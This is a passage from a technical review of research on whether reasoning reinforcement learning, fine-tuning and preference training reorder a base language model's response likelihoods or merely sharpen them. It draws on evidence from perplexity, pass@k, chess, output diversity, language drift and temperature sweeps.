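*The Invisible Leash* also scores the same reasoning texts, taken from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, under both models. On a set of olympiad problems, the DeepSeek-R1 texts for problems that only the starting model had solved had an average perplexity of 1.17 under that model and 1.25 under ProRL. For problems that only ProRL had solved, average perplexity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. ProRL thus made the less predictable texts more likely and the more predictable ones less likely. Sharpening the starting distribution could not do this to two responses to the same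 prompt. However, these texts answer different problems and perplexity is a per-token average, so the result only suggests reordering.

Some kinds of training can extend a model beyond its starting range. *The Invisible Leash* compares fine-tuning on example solutions with DAPO, using the same base model and set of problems. With 256 attempts per problem, fine-tuning kept or increased the number of solved problems on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Imitation can make a solution more likely even if the model would never have sampled it, because the text comes from another source.

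### Finishing, reliability and reach

A model can solve more problems without finding new solutions, because every test also limits response length. Yang compared 20 released reasoning models with the models they were trained from, using eight samples per problem on physics and mathematics. All the starting models already reasoned at length, as ProRL's did.

If a model finishes a share f of its responses within the limit and a share c of those are right, its accuracy is f × c. With f′ and c′ for the trained model, the change splits into two parts:

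finishing = (f′ − f) × c′

reliability = f × (c′ − c)

Suppose a model finishes 60 percent of its responses and gets 50 percent of those right, and training raises these figures to 80 and 55 percent. Overall accuracy rises from 30 to 44 percent. Of that 14-point gain, 11 points come from finishing more responses and 3 from getting more of the finished ones right.

Yang takes the trained model's score on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, then subtracts the same quantity with the models reversed. Yang calls the difference "reach." The subtraction matters because eight wrong answers are compatible with a success rate as high as 31 percent. In physics, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the trained models alone solved 128 such problems, and the starting models alone solved 153.

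With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82 percent of the change in accuracy. When the starting model had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain was in reliability. Reach never exceeded 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets.

Yang examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. The starting models solved 87 of them when given 56 more attempts. Most of the apparent gains on the other 57 disappeared in new samples or came from differences in how the answer was written, and five remained. Yang also used language models to look for the step that made a trained model's solution succeed where the starting model's had failed. In one check on problems that the starting model sometimes solved, they labeled 26 steps decisive and found all of them in other samples from the starting model.

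Finding the steps doesn't show how the starting model ranks whole solutions. In 17 of those 26 cases, it had also written the step in a wrong solution without carrying it through. Training a model to carry such steps through makes right solutions more likely relative to wrong ones, which may well reverse their order.

The result also depends on what counts as unsolved. Reach excludes problems on which the starting model ran out of tokens, and ProRL trained its second version with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which the starting model often hit. If those unfinished problems counted as unsolved, ProRL's reach would be 6.7 points. The analysis is one author's preprint and relies partly on language models as judges, but it weakens the argument from training length because longer training was hardly associated with more reach across the 16 models with a known number of training steps.

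### Correct chess moves that rose from the tail

Chess has a small set of legal moves, so researchers can calculate how likely a model was to choose each one, which they can rarely do for the possible steps in mathematics. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on records of human games, then on examples of reasoning written as sequences of moves, and finally with reasoning RL on puzzles, where a model earned a reward only if it got every move right.

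They tested whether raising the pre-RL model's move probabilities to a single power would give the final model's. For each position, they averaged the probability of every legal move over 128 samples of reasoning. The overall exponent rose during training, so RL sharpened the choice of moves on average. But the fit was only moderate, and the exponent varied widely between positions.

On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favored. On harder ones, it more often raised a correct move from below 5 percent probability into the top three, which means the ranking of moves changed. Training also strengthened wrong moves more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones. For the larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat.

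Shen and colleagues describe the promoted moves as nearly absent before RL, but the 5 percent threshold is generous, since a move with a probability of 4 percent would appear about 40 times in 1,024 attempts. They also compare against the model after supervised fine-tuning rather than the one trained only on games. Each move's probability is a sum over many lines of reasoning, so sharpening complete responses could change the order of moves, as it can with final answers in mathematics.

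What a model knows before RL seems to matter too. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) describes using RL to train two general language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on chess. Their puzzle accuracy stopped improving early, even after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of chess reasoning from OpenAI's o3. The paper suggests that the models may have learned too little about chess in pretraining for RL to build on.

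### How small updates can build an improbable response

Repeated tilting can make a very improbable response common. ProRL uses a KL penalty but periodically replaces the model it measures the distance from with the current one. If each round reaches its optimum for the same reward r, the result after m rounds is

q_m(y) ∝ p(y) exp(m × r(y)/β)

This is the same as a single round with a penalty of β/m. With β = 0.5, each round multiplies the odds of a right response against a wrong one by about 7.4. A right response that starts at one millionth the probability of a wrong one would overtake it in the seventh round. Repeated sharpening has no such effect, because raising probabilities to a power several times is the same as raising them once to a larger power, which keeps their order. A response below the gain threshold described earlier only becomes rarer.

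A real run, however, gets rewards only for the responses it samples. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a problem if every sample fails, since each response scores the group's average. But a long run draws many samples. Yue and colleagues used 128 problems per step with eight responses each, so 3,000 steps would produce about three million responses. A useful behavior that occurs in one response in 10,000 would appear about 300 times, although a test with 1,024 samples would probably miss it.

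Training can also assemble a rare response from more common parts. Suppose a solution needs ten independent choices, each with a probability of 10 percent. The base model makes all ten together once in ten billion attempts. But each choice appears in a tenth of the samples, so if each helps a little by itself, training can reinforce them separately, even if no early sample contains all ten. Once each has risen to 90 percent, the model makes all ten choices in 35 percent of its responses.

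If the choices earn a reward only in combination, the model may never receive a first reward. Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings, one that moved the first digit to the end and one that added three to the first digit. Three small models learned each operation almost perfectly, but they solved none of 150 problems that required a sequence of both, even with 64 attempts per problem. After reasoning RL, two of the models remained at zero accuracy, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, reached an average of 47.6 percent.

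Before RL, Gemma had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, so this ability was not entirely new. Those rare successes probably gave RL a starting point. The other models needed help to reach one. After 100 worked examples of combined operations, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6.4 percent of the test problems per attempt, and RL then raised this to 45.2 percent.

Yang found a similar dependence in a short training run on physics with an 8-billion-parameter model. Training repeatedly on 60 hard problems raised the model's success rate on them from 10 to 28 percent but did not improve its performance on the other hard problems.

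### Drift in the language of reasoning

Reasoning models sometimes write text that people would not. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, collect several cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with RL directly from a base model, switched between English and Chinese while reasoning. A penalty for switching made the text easier to read but lowered performance. An excerpt from GPT-5's reasoning contains fragments such as "Ear illusions" among remarks about code. Sullivan and Koller also cite Jose (2025), who found that removing the illegible passages from models' reasoning made the models considerably less accurate, so the passages apparently helped.

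Frequent use of such words would be good evidence of reordering if they were very unlikely under the base model. Suppose a response contains 20 odd words, each with a base probability of 1 in 100,000 where an ordinary word had a probability of 50 percent. Other things equal, the version with ordinary words would be about 10⁹⁴ times more probable under the base model. But base-model probabilities aren't available for any of these cases. Language mixing may not be very unlikely, since bilingual people also switch languages and pretraining text contains examples of it.

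Sullivan and Koller's explanation is that a reward for the final answer doesn't constrain the wording of the reasoning. They define drift as the average KL divergence KL(P ‖ q), where P is the distribution of human writing and q is the distribution of the model's output. They prove that RL can increase drift without limit while accuracy never falls, whereas drift from fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples is bounded. They also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can earn.

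The last theorem doesn't establish that better reasoning has to become harder to read. A model that always gives the right answer assigns zero probability to the wrong answers that people sometimes write, so its drift is infinite even if its reasoning is in ordinary English. Infinite drift by itself is no evidence of reordering, because sharpening a model until it always gave its most likely response would also produce infinite drift.

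Their experiment measures legibility instead. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, either with DAPO or by fine-tuning on example solutions, with five runs of each. They then cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points and asked other models to guess its final answer without seeing the question. The last column gives the area between the two resulting curves, and a negative value means that the RL reasoning was harder to follow.

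| Model | Right before training | Right after RL | Legibility, RL minus fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 0.02 |

In the first column, a response counts as right if either its first or its last answer was correct, because the base models kept writing new questions after answering. For Qwen, about two thirds of the accuracy gain came from learning to stop, and its reasoning remained as legible as after fine-tuning. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift appears when a task is new to the base model. That is plausible, but a model that is right in 8 percent of its attempts can probably solve many of the problems within a few dozen tries, so "new" here means hard but within reach. The study also covers only three models and one set of problems, so it can't separate the effect of novelty from other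 differences between the models.

The separate runs also diverged from one another. Llama and Gemma models trained by RL from the same start were worse at following one another's reasoning than the fine-tuned models were. If training only sharpened the base model, runs with similar exponents should end up with similar wording, because each power of the base distribution is a single fixed target. A reward that doesn't depend on wording has many equally good targets, and which one a run approaches can depend on the samples it draws early.

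## Alignment tuning and reasoning training compared

Studies of alignment tuning mostly count shifted tokens or refusals, while studies of reasoning RL mostly count solved problems, so their results are hard to compare. A few studies apply the same measure to several kinds of training and find large differences, but these differences don't match the division between alignment tuning and reasoning training.

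### Imitation and reinforcement learning on the same problems

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated correct solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. In reasoning RL, it wrote its own solutions, and GRPO rewarded those with correct answers.

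They then measured the KL divergence between each tuned model's next-token distributions and the base model's. They also looked up the base model's rank for every token the tuned models wrote and averaged the shift in rank. The imitation model in the table learned from solutions without long visible reasoning.

| | Base | Imitation | Reasoning RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from base, MATH-500 | | 0.372 | 0.084 |
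| KL divergence from base, IFEval | | 0.283 | 0.019 |
| Average rank shift | | 10.6 | 0.98 |
| MATH-500 accuracy | 60.4% | 77.2% | 87.8% |
| IFEval accuracy | 69.2% | 41.4% | 70.0% |

Reinforcement learning improved mathematics more than imitation did while changing the model's predictions less. Imitation also made the model much worse at following instructions.

In one of Huan and colleagues' examples, a puzzle about the weights of imaginary creatures, 15 tokens of the RL model's response had changed rank, compared with 390 for an imitation model. In another, a request to write a resignation email, the counts were 14 and 158. The imitation model's shifted tokens included "Wait" and "Hmm" even in the email task, while the RL model's included "formally" and the angle brackets the user had asked for. The raw counts may exaggerate the contrast, because a model that reasons at length before writing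 an email has more tokens that can shift.

Small per-token divergences can add up to a large one over a whole response, because the KL divergence between two models' responses is the sum of the per-token divergences along the tuned model's text. At 0.084 per token, the total for a 500-token solution is 42, so a solution written by the tuned model is typically about e⁴², or 10¹⁸, times as likely under that model as under the base model. At 0.372 per token, the factor is about 10⁸¹. Neither factor establishes reordering, since sharpening also multiplies the probability of the responses it favors.

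Both of these models learned mathematics, so the experiment compares imitation with reinforcement learning and provides little evidence about alignment tuning. It also changes two things at once, because the imitation model learned by a different method and from another model's text.

### Where variety falls

The developers of the Olmo 3 models released a checkpoint after each stage, so the stages can be compared. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* samples 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, removes the reasoning, and measures how much the final answers differ in meaning, using the average distance between their sentence embeddings. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

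| Stage | Reasoning model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity remaining | 38% | 34% |

The reasoning model lost most of its variety during fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, before it received any reward for right answers. The assistant was fine-tuned on examples from a wider range of sources, and it lost less variety at this stage and more during DPO. The developers started the assistant's fine-tuning from the reasoning model's fine-tuned checkpoint, so the two sets of figures are not independent. The assistant's smaller loss at this stage is therefore a partial recovery of the variety the reasoning model had lost.

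Six other models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model and kept 93 percent of its diversity on average. But they improved little, answering between 49.8 and 61.0 percent of GSM8K problems correctly with greedy decoding, compared with about 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for the full reasoning model. Their results are therefore little evidence of how much diversity a model keeps when reinforcement learning greatly changes its accuracy.

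Diversity can fall because a model stops giving wrong answers or because its right answers become more alike. Exact tilting by correctness would only remove the wrong answers, while sharpening would also concentrate the right ones. On the math tasks, 57 to 64 percent of the diversity loss remained when the paper compared only correct responses, so removing errors can't account for the whole loss. On HumanEval the share was under 10 percent, which is much closer to what exact tilting would produce. Imitating two teachers could also make correct answers more alike, so this narrowing doesn't establish that the models were sharpened.

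### What a temperature sweep can show

If training only sharpened a model, raising its temperature might restore the lost variety. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tried this with models that played particular respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each prompt described a person in about 60 words, and the model replied with one integer on a scale of 4 or 10 points. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the real respondents in the same country, so a ratio of 1 means the simulated people disagree as much as the real ones.

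With greedy decoding, the ratio was 1.22 for the base Llama 3.1 70B. It was 0.59 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.64 after DPO and 0.60 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Further DPO on survey answers lowered the DPO model's ratio from 0.64 to 0.50. When asked whether a man is justified in beating his wife, the resulting model answered "never" for all 1,544 simulated respondents, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44 out of 10.

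Raising the temperature from 0 to 1.0 changed only 3.7 percent of this model's answers and moved the ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. The ratio moved from 0.62 to 0.65 for Qwen 3.5 9B, a smaller model also trained with DPO on survey answers. Ziaei concludes that temperatures in this range can't recover the lost spread.

This range of temperatures is too low to test for sharpening. At a temperature of 1, a model samples from its own distribution, which leaves the effect of training in place. If the tuned probabilities are the base probabilities raised to the power α and renormalized, sampling a one-token answer at a temperature of α recovers the base distribution. Suppose a base model gives three answers probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and training raises them to the fifth power. The tuned model then gives the top answer 97 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, and returns to the base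 probabilities only at a temperature of 5.

The greedy answers are better evidence. Raising response probabilities to a power keeps the most probable response to each prompt the same, so it can't change the spread of greedy answers across respondents. That spread fell from 1.22 to 0.59 after tuning, but the fall may partly reflect a change of prompt, because the base model received plain text and the tuned model a chat template. The prompt stayed the same during the later training on survey answers, and greedy accuracy rose from 49.7 to 57.9 percent, so the top answer must have changed for at least 8.2 percent of the questions. Since each response is little more than an integer and a stop token, this is close to observing directly that tuning reordered whole responses.

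For longer responses, even a high enough temperature would not undo sharpening. In the next-token formula that Ji and colleagues use, the power distribution multiplies p(w | c)^α by a sum over every completion, here called S(c, w). Sampling this model at temperature α gives

p(w | c) × S(c, w)^(1/α)

before rescaling, so the effect of the completions remains. In the earlier example, sharpening with α = 2 raised an opening with a single continuation from 40 to 98 percent, at the expense of one with 100 continuations. Sampling that sharpened model at a temperature of 2 still gives the promoted opening 87 percent, more than twice its original share.

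A temperature sweep may fail to restore variety in long text even if training exactly sharpened the distribution over whole responses. Restored variety doesn't establish sharpening either, because the base model may have ranked the new responses differently. A sweep that extends far enough above 1 can rule out the narrower idea that training only lowered the temperature at each token. Yue and colleagues' comparison at matched output variety was a test of this kind.

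Restoring variety can also lower quality. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) drew 64 responses to each open-ended prompt from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and grouped them by meaning. Nearly all the responses to a typical prompt fell into one group. The base model of the same size gave varied responses, while a larger instruct model from the same family was as uniform as the small one. Raising the temperature lowered quality by a net 0.64 points on a ten-point scale. This drop doesn't show whether tuning had reordered the base model's likelihoods or sharpened them, because moving a tuned model partway back toward a weaker base model would probably lower quality in either case.

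### How closely the reward follows base likelihood

"Alignment" and "reasoning" describe what developers want a model to learn. Whether training reorders responses depends more directly on the reward, the source of the training text, the strength of the KL penalty and the length of the run. These factors often vary together, so a difference they cause between two models can easily look like a difference between alignment and reasoning.

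We can split any reward into a part that follows base log-probability and a remainder u that is uncorrelated with it:

r(y) = a log p(y) + u(y)

The optimum of KL-regularized training is then

q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + a/β) exp(u(y)/β)

This has the same form as the typicality-bias formula, but it applies to any reward, and a can be negative. A positive a pushes toward sharpening. If a is between −β and 0, the exponent is between 0 and 1, which flattens the base distribution. If a is below −β, the exponent is negative, so among responses with the same u, those less likely under the base model become the more likely ones.

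Reasoning rewards and preference rewards can each correlate positively or negatively with the base model's likelihoods. On easy mathematics problems, the base model probably gives correct answers higher likelihood than wrong ones, but on hard problems it may do the reverse. Human raters seem to prefer familiar text in general, but OpenAI's reward for a playful personality gave higher scores to text that mentioned goblins.

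Mittal and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the reward matters. They trained one model with either a likelihood reward or a correctness reward, and only the likelihood reward led to collapse. Ziaei also varied the reward, training Qwen 3.5 9B with GRPO in both cases. Rewarding the model for matching each respondent's answer barely changed accuracy, from 38.4 percent to 38.6 percent, and left the spread ratio at 0.70. A reward equal to the share of people in the respondent's country who gave the answer raised accuracy to 47.5 percent but cut the ratio to 0.21.

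The second reward favors the most common human answer rather than reproducing the range of human opinion. If people choose three answers 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time, a model that gives those answers in the same proportions gets an average reward of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. A model that always gives the most common answer gets 0.50. Training with this reward can therefore produce very uniform output without sharpening the base model, because the most common human answer may not be the one the base model rated most likely.

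### Where the training text comes from

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the average of −log q(y) over the example responses, an objective with no term that preserves the base model's ranking. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the optimum is the distribution of the examples, which does not depend on the base probabilities. In practice the base probabilities still matter, because training starts from the base weights and stops before reaching that optimum. Reinforcement learning on a model's own samples stays closer to the base model.

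In *Think Outside the Policy*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) changed the source of the training text in reinforcement learning. Ordinary GRPO used eight responses that the model wrote after reading only the problem. In their version, the model wrote one more response after also reading a worked example. If that response had the right answer, it replaced one of the eight, and training treated it as if the model had read only the problem.

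Training this way can make a solution likely without a worked example, even if the model previously favored it only after one. This may require reordering the base model's likelihoods. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the method raised average pass@32 on mathematics from 68.3 percent with GRPO to 74.9 percent. Doubling the number of ordinary responses reached only 69.8 percent, so the amount of sampling doesn't explain the gain.

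Huang and colleagues also tracked how often each model's tokens departed from the base model's top choices. The rates were similar over the first 60 percent of a response. After that, the ordinary GRPO model increasingly returned to the base model's choices, and the model trained on the prompted solutions did so more slowly. Replaying a response through the base model always produces some late agreement. The two methods also differed in more than the source of their text, because the new one gave extra weight to tokens that were improbable without the worked example.

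The content of the text also matters. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) used both supervised fine-tuning and GRPO to train models on competitive programming problems, in their original form or rewritten as everyday stories with step-by-step solutions. The table gives Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on six general reasoning benchmarks, which was 58.9 percent before this training.

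| Training data | Imitation | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original programming problems | 45.1% | 56.5% |
| Rewritten problems | 61.6% | 62.7% |

Changing the data changed the score by 16.5 points under imitation and 6.2 under GRPO, as one would expect if imitation takes more from its text. Imitation damaged the model's other abilities in Huan and colleagues' experiment, but here imitating the rewritten solutions improved general reasoning, which weakens any general claim that imitation causes such damage. These are benchmark scores, which don't show how either method changed the ranking of responses.

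Researchers could separate the effect of the training method from that of the text source by fine-tuning one copy of a base model on its own correct solutions and another copy on a different model's correct solutions to the same problems. If the rank shift is small in the first copy and large in the second, the source explains most of the gap that Huan and colleagues found.

### The strength of the KL penalty

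A weaker KL penalty makes reordering easier. By this measure, reasoning RL should reorder more than preference training, because many reasoning runs drop the penalty that preference training usually keeps. The RL stage of Olmo 3's reasoning model, for example, had none.

If the reward itself favors likely text, weakening the penalty only partly removes the obstacle to reordering. The condition for overtaking given under typicality bias applies here too, with a in place of b. With a = 0.05, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the required advantage in u from 0.15 to 0.06 per unit of the gap in log-probability. Removing the penalty completely reduces it only to 0.05.

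The evidence on the effect of the penalty alone is poor. Meng and colleagues' comparison of DAPO with SimpleRL can't isolate it, because DAPO makes other changes besides dropping the penalty. The Olmo comparison doesn't vary the penalty at all. A direct test would repeat one run at several values of β, stop each run at the same accuracy, and compare the log-probabilities that the resulting models assign to a fixed set of responses.

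### The length of training

More updates can change the model more, but whether they tend to reorder the base model's likelihoods or sharpen them further depends on the reward, as the comparison of repeated tilting with repeated sharpening showed.

Differences in the amount of training also complicate comparisons between stages. Supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3's reasoning model used about 2.3 million examples, while reinforcement learning used about 105,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning draws several responses per prompt, but part of the difference in lost diversity may still come from the amount of training rather than the method.

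Studies that vary training length within one method give mixed results. Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 on the training problems fall as a run continued, and Yang found almost no relation between training steps and newly solvable problems across released models. ProRL's gains on some puzzles, however, suggest that longer training can help. Among the Olmo models trained directly by reinforcement learning, a code model with a longer run gave more varied answers on HumanEval than the base model. None of these studies measured how models rank responses, so they can't show whether longer training reorders more responses or only strengthens an early change.

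### The five behaviors side by side

For each behavior, the table lists two ways of producing it without changing the base model's ranking, and the kind of measurement that could show whether the ranking changed.

| Behavior | Could a power reproduce it? | Could a prompt? | Measured on whole responses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction format | Unlikely, because strong sharpening favors empty responses | Mostly, in open-ended conversation | Partly, for the single most probable response |
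| Refusal | Stock phrases, yes; long explanations, probably not | Yes, in some base models | No |
| Persona | Only if the assistant's text is predictable enough | Partly | No |
| Style | Stock jokes, perhaps; rare words and greater length, probably not | Greetings and lists, yes | No |
| Reasoning | Much of the gain on easier problems, little on harder ones | Partly | No, only per-token averages |

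Even where a prompt works, training may have reordered the responses to the bare prompt.

### Does alignment tuning reorder while reasoning RL sharpens?

Yoshida and colleagues provide the best evidence that alignment tuning reorders a base model's likelihoods. They found that LLaMA-7B and Alpaca had different most probable responses to over half of the prompts. The best evidence that reasoning RL sharpens the likelihoods is that Karan and Du's sampler recovered most of GRPO's gain on MATH-500 without any training. Huan and colleagues' results seem to support this division, since reinforcement learning changed token ranks far less than imitation did.

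The weakest part of this position is its assumption that alignment tuning typically uses imitation and reasoning training typically uses reinforcement learning. The model that changed most in Huan and colleagues' study had been trained on mathematics, and Olmo 3's reasoning model lost most of its variety while learning to imitate reasoning text. Sharpening also fails to match reasoning RL on harder problems and newer models, where power sampling recovered at most about a quarter of the gain.

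Alternatively, both kinds of training may reorder responses by changing a few tokens. Lin and colleagues found that only 5 to 8 percent of an assistant's tokens had shifted, and the experiment that inserted an RL model's tokens into a base model's solutions recovered about 90 percent of the gain with 4 percent of the tokens. These shares of tokens are similar, but only the 4 percent figure includes tokens that the base model ranked second or third.

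Its weakness is that it draws conclusions about whole responses from shifts in individual tokens. As the earlier examples showed, a few shifted tokens don't prove that responses were reordered, or imply that the change was small. "Sparse" also poorly describes Huan and colleagues' imitation model, which had 390 shifted tokens in one answer.

Ziaei's experiment comes closest to a response-level comparison of several methods on one model. The greedy accuracy of Qwen 3.5 9B rose by 14.5 points after supervised fine-tuning on survey answers, by 14.6 after DPO, and by 9.1 after GRPO with the popularity reward. Each method must have changed the model's top answer on at least that share of the questions, so imitation, preference training and reinforcement learning can all reorder likelihoods. This counts against a difference in kind between the methods.

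Results from survey questions are less informative about long reasoning. A survey question has at most ten possible answers, so even an unlikely one has a fair chance of appearing among a model's samples and earning a reward. A proof can be written in far more ways, and reinforcement learning can promote only those the model samples or can assemble from parts of other samples. Reasoning RL may therefore stay closer to the base ranking than imitation does because the model seldom produces the responses that would have to move furthest, rather than because a correctness reward preserves the order of responses.
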